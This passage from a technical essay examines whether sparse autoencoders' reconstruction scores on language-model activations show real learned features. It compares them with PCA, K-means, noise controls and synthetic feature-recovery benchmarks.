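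log₂K ≥ (r/2) log₂(1/D), which gives D ≥ K^(−2/r).

Because the variance is 1 in every direction, D is also the unexplained share of the variance. The exponent comes from the width of the clusters. Each of the K clusters takes up about 1/K of the volume, so its width is proportional to K^(−1/r) and its squared error to K^(−2/r).

| Rank of the isotropic Gaussian | Most that 16,384 centroids can explain |
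|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 14 | 75% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 512 | 4% |

At rank 14, the 14-bit centroid index provides one bit per direction, and each bit per direction divides the smallest possible squared error by four. Explaining 90% of the variance of rank-r data therefore takes at least 10^(r/2) centroids. This is feasible at rank 10, where the minimum is 100,000, but not at rank 100, where it is 10⁵⁰.

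This limit applies to new data. Centroids can do much better on the data used to place them. With 100,000 activations and 16,384 centroids, each cluster has about six members. Even if the clusters were random groups, their averages would explain about 16% of the variance in that sample, because each member makes up about a sixth of its cluster's average. With a million activations, the figure falls to under 2%. stefanhex used samples of both sizes.

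When the variances are unequal, the best code gives bits only to directions whose variance is above a cut-off level. It reduces the error in each of those directions to that level and discards the other directions completely. With more bits, the level falls and the code keeps more directions.

When 4,096 directions have variances proportional to 1/i, the 14 bits are spread over only the first 21 directions, and clustering can explain at most about 30% of the variance. If all 4,096 variances were equal, clustering could explain at most 0.5%. If a single direction held 90% of the variance, a few dozen centroids spaced along it would explain nearly 90%, regardless of the number of other directions.

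K-means scored 72–87% in stefanhex's measurements on a small language model with 512 coordinates per activation. Given the limits above, an isotropic Gaussian could score that high only if it had no more than about 10 to 15 dimensions, so the activations must differ greatly from an isotropic cloud in 512 dimensions. They could have a steep spectrum or form tight clusters, for example because the same tokens recur, but the clustering score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

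stefanhex suggested comparing the result with random Gaussian data and posted a tentative figure of 70–85%, with a warning that the code was unchecked and the number not to be trusted. If the random data were isotropic in 512 dimensions, the figure would be impossible on new data. With a sufficiently steep spectrum, it would be plausible, and the high clustering score would then say little about clusters.

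Sparse sums are hard to cluster for a different reason. A centroid can represent one combination of active features, but there are about 2¹⁷² ways to choose 20 features out of 3,200. Clustering suits data in which one feature is active at a time, as in the earlier example of three vectors in a plane.

### Why a large dictionary beats PCA on pure noise

In an isotropic Gaussian with 512 dimensions, any fixed direction explains 1/512, or 0.2%, of the variance. The best of 16,384 random directions for a single activation typically explains about 3% of that activation's squared length, roughly 17 times the average, entirely because there are many directions to choose from.

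A method can then repeat the choice on the remaining error, so that the first entry describes the signal and each later entry describes the error left by those before it. Jeong and Kim analyse this procedure. If each step leaves at most a share D of the squared length, k steps leave at most Dᵏ. With the best possible dictionary of M entries in d dimensions, D approaches M^(−2/d), so the error after k steps approaches M^(−2k/d). They prove this for dictionaries that grow exponentially with d, and show that no dictionary of that kind can do better for a fixed number of entries. Almost any signal, even one without structure, has an accurate sparse description in such a dictionary.

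For 16,384 entries in 512 dimensions, the formula gives a factor of about 0.963 per step. After 32 steps, 0.30 of the variance remains, so the dictionary explains 70%. This figure is better read as an approximate ceiling than as a prediction, because a dictionary of this size is far from exponentially large and SAEs are less flexible than a step-by-step search. A floor of 32% is easier to establish, because an SAE can explain that much with 32 active entries by using 512 perpendicular axes and their negatives, which take up only 1,024 of the 16,384 entries.

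The first 32 principal directions explain 6% of the same data. A well-trained SAE could therefore beat PCA by a factor of five or more on data with no structure, using the same number of active coefficients. At 8 bits per coefficient, PCA can use 73 coefficients for the same total number of bits as the SAE, but it still explains only 14%.

The ceiling is even higher at smaller widths. Jeong and Kim's paper includes a more general lower bound on the error, which they credit to Fletcher and colleagues. For 20 active entries out of 3,200 in 100 dimensions, this bound allows up to about 97% explained variance on an isotropic Gaussian. The true dictionary reaches 100% on the corresponding sparse sums, so in theory the gap between real features and pure noise could be as small as about 3 percentage points at this sparsity.

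On real data, learning the directions can still make a large difference. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that neural networks computed from satellite images, one vector per pixel. As a baseline, they fixed a dictionary of random unit vectors and trained only the encoder. On the 64-dimensional AlphaEarth vectors, the SAEs left about an eighth as much variance unexplained as this baseline. The SAEs also reconstructed both sets of vectors better than PCA did with the same number of active coefficients.

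Evenly spread random directions are at a disadvantage when the spectrum is steep, because most of them point mainly along directions with little variance. Korznikov and colleagues reduced this disadvantage in their tests of random dictionaries by also drawing directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations.

### The spectrum-matched Gaussian as a control

An isotropic Gaussian is the wrong comparison for real activations, whose variances are very unequal. PCA and clustering would both do better on the activations because of the spectrum alone, and so would an SAE. The spectrum-matched Gaussian removes this difference. A test with it has four steps:

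1. Compute the mean and covariance of a large sample of real activations.
2. Draw the same number of vectors from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
3. Train each method separately on both datasets, with the same budget and settings.
4. Compare explained variance on new samples from each.

PCA should score the same on both datasets, apart from sampling error. For clustering and SAEs, any difference between the two scores comes from structure that the covariance does not describe. Suppose PCA explained 50% of the variance in both datasets, while an SAE explained 85% in the real data and 80% in the control. Only five points of the SAE's score would reflect such structure, even though it beat PCA by 35 points on the real data.

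Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian takes the most bits to describe to a given mean squared error, so real activations with the same covariance can be no harder to compress than the Gaussian control. This also makes the control easy to beat, because clusters, curved surfaces and sparse features would each make real activations more compressible. A gap between the scores therefore does not show which of them is present.

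Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison between SAEs trained on sparse sums of features and SAEs trained on Gaussian data. The sums drew on 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five active on average, and the Gaussian controls had the same mean and standard deviation. The researchers varied the sparsity penalty and recorded the explained variance at each level of sparsity. At the same explained variance, SAE activations were much sparser on the sums than on the controls. The gap was smaller between GloVe word embeddings and their control.

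Matching the standard deviation is weaker than matching the whole covariance. The feature frequencies in these sparse sums are very unequal, so a few directions hold much of the variance. A control that matched the variance of each coordinate but had no correlations between them would have a flatter spectrum, and the SAE would do worse on it for that reason alone. If the controls lacked these correlations, some of the gap could come from this difference in spectrum.

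A few directions with extremely high variance can hide a real gap in scores. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which up to 99.9% of the activation variance lies along the first principal direction, because of extremely large activation values. If all the other directions together hold 0.1% of the variance, a method that reconstructs them perfectly scores only 0.1 percentage points more than one that ignores them. One SAE in the paper explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan remove the first principal direction before training the SAE, then add that component back to the reconstruction. Removing this direction from both the activations and their Gaussian copy would make the control informative again.

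A nonlinear layer can create compressible structure without any training, so beating the control doesn't show that training produced the structure either. Heap and colleagues also passed the sparse sums and the Gaussian vectors through a small two-layer network with random weights. The outputs from the sparse sums were only slightly easier to encode sparsely than those from the Gaussian vectors. For the word vectors, the random network made both the real data and the Gaussian controls easier to encode. Separating this effect from that of learning requires activations from an untrained copy of the network as a further control.

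## PCA, clustering and sparse autoencoders on real activations at equal budgets

Two comparisons on real activations use nearly equal budgets. Stefan Heimersheim (stefanhex) gave K-means and SAEs dictionaries of the same size, and Delisle and Tan gave PCA and SAEs the same number of active coefficients. The better SAEs outperformed K-means and PCA, but their margin depends heavily on the model and on how the variance is spread.

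### Clustering against sparse autoencoders

Heimersheim at first took the high explained variance of SAEs as good evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. He then considered a simpler explanation, that activations fall into clusters and SAEs exploit this. If so, K-means should explain about as much variance as SAEs do.

He tested this on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 coordinates. The SAEs had about 4,000 or 16,000 entries and came from a public suite associated with *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs.

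K-means, with an L0 of 1, explained 72–87% of the variance, while the better SAEs often explained more than 90%. Heimersheim also applied PCA before clustering to get a comparison with more active entries, and this combination did about as well as basic SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, the clustering and SAE results lay roughly on a straight line, so clustering looked like the extreme end of the SAEs' trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

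The first version of the post gave clustering an inflated score of 90% and put PCA with clustering ahead of the SAEs at most sparsity levels. Josh Engels tried to reproduce the clustering result on Pythia and got only 60%. He got 72% with Heimersheim's scoring code, so he suspected an error in the formula. He and Adam Karvonen, the lead author of SAEBench, pointed out the errors, and Heimersheim corrected them.

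Heimersheim did not subtract the mean when computing the variance, but this error barely changed the results. A more serious error was mixing two definitions of explained variance.

One commenter repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. Clustering explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active entries explained about 95%. Engels found that an SAE on GPT-2 needed about four active entries to match clustering.

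Clustering uses fewer bits than the SAE in that match. Choosing one of 3,072 centroids takes about 12 bits. If the SAE also had 3,072 entries, choosing four of them would take 42 bits, and their coefficients would take another 32 at 8 bits each. But clustering can't practically use a larger budget. The SAE with 32 active entries uses about 509 bits by the same count, and a clustering code of that length would need 2⁵⁰⁹ centroids.

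The training was not matched either. Another commenter asked whether K-means had made several passes over its data and the SAEs only one, which would favour K-means. Heimersheim himself thought the Pythia-70M SAEs might be weak.

### One direction with most of the variance

An isotropic Gaussian could reach 72–87% only with about 10 to 15 dimensions or fewer, so the activations must have clusters or a steep spectrum. Pythia-70M appears to have a very steep spectrum, since Delisle and Tan later found that the first principal direction holds 82% of the variance in layer 3, one of the two layers Heimersheim used.

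This direction dominates because of massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Unusually long activation vectors occur at 1.4–2.9% of tokens in the three models for which Delisle and Tan give a count (GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B).

A small group of distant activations is easy to cluster. Suppose that 2% of activations lie at one faraway point along the first direction, and the other 98% do not vary along it. If the distance between the two groups is about 15 times the typical spread in all the other directions combined, the first direction holds 82% of the variance. Two centroids, one for each group, then explain that 82%, which leaves thousands of other centroids to explain some of the remaining 18%.

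The score could be just as high if the activations had no clusters. A reasonable imitation of Pythia-70M's activations is a Gaussian with 82% of its variance along one direction and the rest spread over 511 others, where the i-th largest has variance proportional to 1/i. The 64 largest of these 511 directions hold 70% of the variance outside the first direction, compared with 66% in Delisle and Tan's measurements. By the rate–distortion formula, 16,384 centroids can explain at most about 88% of this Gaussian's variance. With 4,096 centroids, the limit is still above 87%.

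Heimersheim's entire range of 72–87% is below these limits, so his result is not evidence that the activations form clusters. His tentative, unchecked figure of 70–85% for random data would support the same conclusion.

This reading depends on his sample having a similarly dominant direction. The lower scores in his range suggest that the direction was weaker in some of his tests, because a few centroids should capture most of a direction with an 82% share. The share can also depend heavily on which tokens are included. In GPT-2, dropping the first token of every text lowers the first direction's share from 97% to 4%. But in Pythia-160M, which is closer to Heimersheim's model, the share only falls from 92% to 88%.

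A dominant direction may also have raised the scores in the GPT-2 replication. In the middle layer of GPT-2, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 86% of the variance outside the first direction with 64 active entries. An SAE with 32 would be unlikely to reach 95% unless a dominant direction raised its score or the layer was much easier to reconstruct.

A cleaner experiment would remove the first principal direction and run K-means on what remains, both for the real activations and for a spectrum-matched Gaussian.

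### PCA with the same number of coefficients

Heimersheim left a detailed comparison with PCA to the then-forthcoming SAEBench paper. Karvonen and colleagues include a PCA baseline in that paper's charts, but it does not have the same budget as the SAEs. They fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated every principal direction as a dictionary entry.

PCA reconstructs activations perfectly if it keeps every principal direction, but its L0 is then roughly the width of the model, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B and 768 for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 values from about 20 to 1,000 on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. A fair comparison with an SAE that has an L0 of 80 would let PCA keep only 80 coefficients.

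The baseline is still useful for other tests in the benchmark, such as how well single entries detect a concept. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as sufficient evidence of quality, because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry and still provide no insight into the model. Such an SAE would in effect be K-means with a centroid for every activation.

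Delisle and Tan ran the matched comparison on the middle layers of nine models. Their SAEs had four times as many entries as the activations had coordinates, and kept 64 active. They tested two forms of PCA. The fixed form uses the same 64 principal directions for every activation, and the adaptive form picks the 64 largest principal coefficients of each activation separately. Both leave out the first principal direction, and all scores measure only the variance outside it.

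For comparison, the last column of the table gives the most that any dictionary of the same size, with 64 active entries, could explain of an isotropic Gaussian. The calculation uses a lower bound on the error, which Jeong and Kim credit to Fletcher and colleagues.

| Model | Width | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Limit on isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 66% | 79% | 88% | 82% |
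| Pythia-160M | 768 | 56% | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 46% | 64% | 86% | 70% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 34% | 47% | 77% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 48% | 57% | 79% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 41% | 53% | 68% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 48% | 56% | 79% | 28% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 26% | 36% | 72% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 31% | 41% | 75% | 25% |

The SAE performs best in every model. Part of its lead over fixed PCA comes from choosing different directions for different inputs, which adds 9 to 18 percentage points even when the dictionary consists of principal directions. Learning the dictionary adds another 10 to 36 points.

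In the Pythia models, the learned dictionary's lead over adaptive PCA grows with width, from 10 points at 512 coordinates to 36 at 4,096. Heimersheim happened to choose Pythia-70M, where the lead is the smallest of the nine models. Sixty-four coefficients are an eighth of Pythia-70M's width but a sixty-fourth of Pythia-6.9B's, so PCA can do much better on the smaller model. The dictionaries also grow with width, from 2,048 entries to 16,384.

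The limits on noise lead to a similar conclusion. For Pythia-70M, a dictionary could in principle explain up to 82% of pure isotropic noise, so the SAE's 88% is unimpressive. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 25% and the SAE explains 75%, so isotropic noise cannot account for its score.

The variance of real activations is spread unevenly across directions. Sixty-four directions hold 31% of Llama's remaining variance, compared with 1.6% if the spectrum were flat. Training the same SAE on Gaussian data with the same spectrum as the activations would show how much of its 34-point lead over adaptive PCA the spectrum does not explain.

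Delisle and Tan scored all the methods on activations from the SAEs' training data, which could have favoured the SAEs. The effect seems small, since the SAEs' average scores on text they had not seen were within 1.5 points of those in the table.

The budgets are also slightly unequal, in PCA's favour. The PCA scores leave out the first direction, but the SAE has to use some of its 64 active entries to reconstruct it. This takes few entries in most models but many in Qwen-2.5-7B. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's SAE uses on average 27 of its 64 active entries for directions that partly align with the first principal direction, compared with between one and three for GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

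Handling the first direction separately, with one extra coefficient, raises the Qwen SAE from 68% to 79%. The extra coefficient explains almost none of this gain. When Delisle and Tan cut the active entries to 63 to bring the total back to 64, the Qwen SAE kept 99% of its improvement. The SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept 68–80% of their much smaller gains.

### The same comparison in bits

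A budget measured in bits must also include the positions of the SAE's active entries. For GPT-2, specifying which 64 of 3,072 entries are active takes about 445 bits, and storing their values at 8 bits each takes another 512, for a total of about 957. Adaptive PCA chooses from only 768 directions, so the same number of bits can encode about 75 coefficients and their positions.

Adaptive PCA would still score well below the SAE's 86% if it had eleven more coefficients, 75 instead of 64. It keeps the largest coefficients first, so each additional one contributes no more than the average of those already kept. Its score could therefore rise from 64% to at most 64% × 75/64 ≈ 75%.

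The result is less clear if the precision can change. A budget of 957 bits allows about 1.25 bits for each of the 768 principal directions. By the rate–distortion formula, the best code of that length could explain at least 82% of the variance, even if the variance were the same in every direction. GPT-2's variance is uneven, which would raise the figure. Real codes fall short of this limit, and the SAE's coefficients might also need fewer than 8 bits. To tell whether the SAE's advantage in coefficients is also an advantage in bits, someone would have to optimise the precision for both methods.

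### Dictionary entries that never fire

Dictionary size is also a misleading budget if many entries are never active. Wang and colleagues call an entry dead if it never activates in 10 million tokens. Dead entries take up memory and computation but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

Low-rank activations can produce dead entries because training usually starts from random directions. Suppose the centred activations occupy 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions. On average, only about a quarter of a random encoder direction's squared length lies inside this subspace. Its entry therefore gets roughly half the score of one whose direction lies entirely inside, if the parts inside the subspace are equally aligned with the activation. An entry whose direction is at right angles to the subspace gets the same score for every input, but a random direction is almost never in that position.

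The entries that TopK sets to zero receive no gradient from the reconstruction error for that input. Entries that happen to fit the data early on can move closer to it and keep being selected, while poorly placed entries stay where they started. This is a plausible explanation for why low-rank activations leave dictionary entries unused, but Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning optimisation dynamics and competition between entries as possibilities.

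Wang and colleagues first found a correlation in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs had more dead entries when their activations had a lower effective rank, as was the case for the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. Since the pattern also appears in those two MLP layers, it seems to follow rank and not just be a peculiarity of attention. They found the same pattern when they trained SAEs with other settings.

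They then tried to prevent the problem with a method called active subspace initialisation:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the activations.
2. Keep the top singular directions as the active subspace.
3. Draw the decoder's directions at random and project them onto this subspace.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train the SAE as usual.

If step 2 keeps all 4,096 directions, the projection changes nothing and the method is ordinary random initialisation. Wang and colleagues found that keeping fewer directions, down to a point, rapidly reduced the number of dead entries for attention outputs and lowered the reconstruction error. The projection sets only the starting values, so training can still move entries out of the subspace. Wang and colleagues checked that the resulting SAEs covered the directions with little variance.

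At a fixed size of 32,768 entries, the method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than a standard TopK SAE. It also did slightly better than a TopK SAE with an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that pushes inactive entries back into use. Unlike the auxiliary loss, it adds almost no computation.

The new initialisation kept its advantage in reconstruction at every size from 16,000 to 1 million entries, but its advantage in dead entries reversed at the largest sizes, where it left more than the auxiliary loss did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the entries revived by the auxiliary loss contribute little. The number of living entries is therefore also an imperfect measure of useful capacity.

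Wang and colleagues reduced dead entries from 87% to less than 1% in SAEs with 1 million entries trained on attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. The reduction came from both the initialisation and a change of optimiser, from the usual Adam to a variant called SparseAdam.

Adam updates each weight using a running average of its past gradients, known as momentum. When an entry is inactive, its current gradient is zero, but momentum keeps moving its weights and can push the entry further from directions where it would be useful. SparseAdam updates only the weights and averages that have a nonzero current gradient, so inactive entries don't move. The fall to less than 1% therefore results from both the initialisation and the optimiser, and we can't tell from it how much of the waste came from low rank.

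An SAE dictionary with 1 million entries, 87% of them dead, has only about 130,000 working entries. Counting all 1 million in a comparison with another method therefore overstates the SAE's budget. Identifying each active entry takes about 3 fewer bits among the working entries than among all 1 million, a difference of nearly 150 bits for an activation with 50 active entries.

The initialisation improves results only marginally at sites without clear low-rank structure. This would be expected if it works by matching the dictionary to the occupied subspace, because matching it to a subspace that fills nearly all the dimensions changes it little.

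## Whether good reconstruction means the right directions were found

Researchers often treat accurate reconstruction from a few active entries as a sign that an SAE has found the features a network uses. They reason that if only 20 entries may be active, an entry that points the wrong way leaves an error that the other 19 can't repair, so a small error means that the entries point the right way.

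Good reconstruction does not prove that the right directions were found, since principal directions can reconstruct data exactly without matching any feature. A large dictionary can also reconstruct pure noise well, even though noise has no features to match. Good reconstruction is most likely to indicate the right directions when sparse features exist and the SAE has the right size and sparsity to represent them.

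Even then, theory guarantees little. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a theorem that Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 for a known dictionary. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary entries (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). If an activation has an exact code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries, no other exact code is as sparse. For μ = 0.15, this covers codes with up to three active entries. SAEs use dozens and also have to learn the dictionary.

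### How to score recovery

On synthetic data, the true features are known, so Korznikov and colleagues match each one to the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity to it. Their threshold is a similarity of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.35 by chance.

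One entry can be the best match for several features under this scheme. For their benchmark SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead pair each entry with a different feature, choosing the pairing with the largest total similarity. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average similarity of these pairs, ignoring signs.

An entry can also have the right direction but fire at the wrong times, so the benchmark treats each entry as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the entry's firings that occur when the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's activations during which the entry fires. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a detector with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 scores 0.72.

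### Equal scores, different directions

Korznikov and colleagues ran their synthetic test on their sums of 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. They gave every SAE 3,200 entries and a target L0 of 20, the average number of active features, so both settings matched the truth. They compared TopK with three other designs:

- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so the number of active entries varies around 20.
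- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.
- Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct each activation from only the first part of the dictionary, which pushes general features towards the start.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any entry.

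A score of 67% is poor for these data, because an SAE could reach about 65% with arbitrary perpendicular axes. But nobody knows the best attainable score for real activations, so 67% could seem reasonable there.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on every activation, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to settle on. This is plausible but untested. The number of active features varies between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's flexible count should suit the data better. BatchTopK's failure seems to come from training, because it could have represented a dictionary with the right directions.

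The test with unequal frequencies is stronger evidence against the inference. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, so ranking them by reconstruction would not have separated them, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

These percentages count every feature equally, but some features fire far more often than others. The most frequent 8% account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features, so TopK missed little that affects a typical activation, while the other three missed features that account for roughly half of all firings.

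The SAE would not be a good detector here even if its encoder's rows were exactly the true features. Overlaps between features would add noise to every score, with a standard deviation of almost half the typical strength of an active feature. About 3,180 features are inactive, and the noise would raise enough of their scores that only about 7 of the 20 highest would belong to active features.

### Random parts on real activations

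There is no list of true features for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a null test. They trained ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and others with one part held at or near random values. If the usual quality measures reflect learned features, the ordinary SAEs should score far higher than the partly random ones.

The SAEs had 32 times as many entries as the activations had coordinates (73,728 for Gemma) and trained on 500 million tokens. Besides explained variance, the comparison used three measures:

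- **Interpretability.** A language model writes a description of an entry from texts that activate it. A second one uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the entry, half of which do. The score is its accuracy.
- **Probing.** A simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single entry that best separates positive from negative examples. Guessing scores 0.5.
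- **Editing.** An intervention on the entries tries to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at the change and success at leaving the rest intact.

The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

| Variant | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
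|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept within 37 degrees of a random start | 78.5% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 57.0% | not given | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 47.5% | above 0.7 for about 30% of entries | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and editing, but this relies on taking the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline came close on all of them. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across both models, two layers of Gemma and two SAE designs. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per variant, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two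 variants are equal.

The most successful baseline is also the least random, because training can turn its entries 37 degrees from their starting directions. A unit vector turned that far has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction, and training can point that component anywhere. An entry can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature, whereas the best of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach less than 0.1.

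This freedom seems to matter a great deal. A decoder frozen at evenly spread random directions explained 43% of the variance. Allowing each direction to move by up to 18 degrees raised this to 69%, and allowing up to 37 degrees raised it to 78.5%. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction, and conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly fixed random directions. But the scores would also fit if the directions had partly aligned with real features.

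Their observations of ordinary training do support part of the argument. After 5% of training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

The frozen decoder is a weak control for probing and interpretability because both depend on when an entry fires. The encoder determines this, and it was still trained. The frozen encoder is the better control for these two measures, and it did worse. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above 0.5, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

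Outside layer 12 of Gemma, the editing test hardly distinguishes a trained SAE from a useless one. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the intended change but leave everything else intact. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 on Llama and in layer 19 of Gemma.

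The null test shows that a high score on these measures is poor evidence of learned features when a partly random SAE scores nearly as high as a fully trained one. It can't show that fully trained SAEs failed to learn features, because two SAEs with the same score may have very different directions. Korznikov and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

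They are less careful about TopK. Because frozen versions of TopK also did well on real activations, they conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data came from the simplified setup. But if these measures can't confirm that an SAE found the features, the same measures can't show that TopK missed them.

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. Across a wide range of Pythia sizes, SAEs trained on activations from random networks often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on activations from trained networks. They trained every part of the SAEs, so their result does not depend on how much a frozen part can still change.

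### Better reconstruction with worse features

SynthSAEBench tests whether good reconstruction means the right directions were found, using larger synthetic data with more structure. About two thirds of its 16,384 features belong to 128 hierarchies. A feature such as "dog" can fire only when its parent, such as "animal", is active, and it never fires together with a sibling such as "bird". The most frequent features fire on 40% of activations and the rarest on one in 2,000.

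In the standard version, the further correlations between feature firings have rank 25. Changing this rank to anything from 1 to 100 made practically no difference to the results.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of features, because they expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has entries. They compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each setting.

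Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but had poor MCC and F1 scores, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores but reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between on both reconstruction and these scores. The pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the firing frequencies or the depth of the hierarchy.

A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its entries one at a time, picking each to fit the error left by the previous ones. This search is more flexible than an ordinary encoder, and it can also fit accidental overlaps between features.

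To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width of the activations from 256 to 1,536 coordinates. The same features overlap more in a narrower space. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose even as its MCC and F1 scores fell. Explained variance fell for every other design.

Pure noise is also easier to reconstruct in fewer dimensions. According to the formula for choosing entries step by step, 25 entries from a dictionary of 4,096 could explain at most about 24% of isotropic noise in 1,536 dimensions, 42% in 768 and 80% in 256. A flexible search can therefore gain more from a narrow space whether or not it finds the features.

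The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 would be perfect detection. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear rule can therefore detect these features accurately from the activations, but the SAEs, which were trained without labels, did not find such rules.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They measured recovery by finding each true feature's highest similarity with any entry, then averaging over all true features.

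| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

The table confirms, as they say, that explained variance can be high while recovery is low, but it also shows the two rising together. At an L0 of 20, both measures rank the designs in the same order, and at 100 the only exception is a near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Reconstruction was therefore useful for ranking these SAEs by the quality of their directions, but unreliable for judging that quality in absolute terms.

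Matryoshka SAEs had the worst recovery in this table but the best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The recovery measures and the training both differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many entries of their Matryoshka SAEs rarely fired at a low L0, so they added a training term to reduce the problem. Rankings of SAE designs seem to depend heavily on such details.

### When the wrong directions reconstruct better

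In the equal-frequency test, the true dictionary would have reconstructed the data better than the dictionaries most of the SAEs learned. When L0 is too small, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data better than the true one. When that happens, better training makes the features worse.

In a two-feature example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE reconstructs activations better with a wrong direction than with the two true ones. The features are perpendicular and have strength 1 when active. Feature 1 fires alone in 40% of activations, both fire together in another 40%, and neither fires in the remaining 20%. The SAE has two entries but can use only one per activation. If its entries are the true features, it misses one whenever both fire, giving a squared error of 1 in 40% of activations, or 0.4 on average. Replacing the second entry with the direction halfway between the features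 reduces the error to zero, because that entry exactly reconstructs the activations with both features and the first entry reconstructs those with feature 1 alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in this kind of setting the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. They also demonstrate this with five perpendicular features, two of which were active on average. The first feature tended to fire with each of the other four. An SAE that started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8 drifted away from it, and its entries for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and it did not appear when the features were uncorrelated.

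The effect was larger with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers using the standard method of comparing SAEs, a plot of sparsity against reconstruction, would have rejected the correct one.

Too large an L0 also caused mixing but left many entries correct, whereas too small an L0 affected every entry and the damage was hard to undo. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down gradually to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

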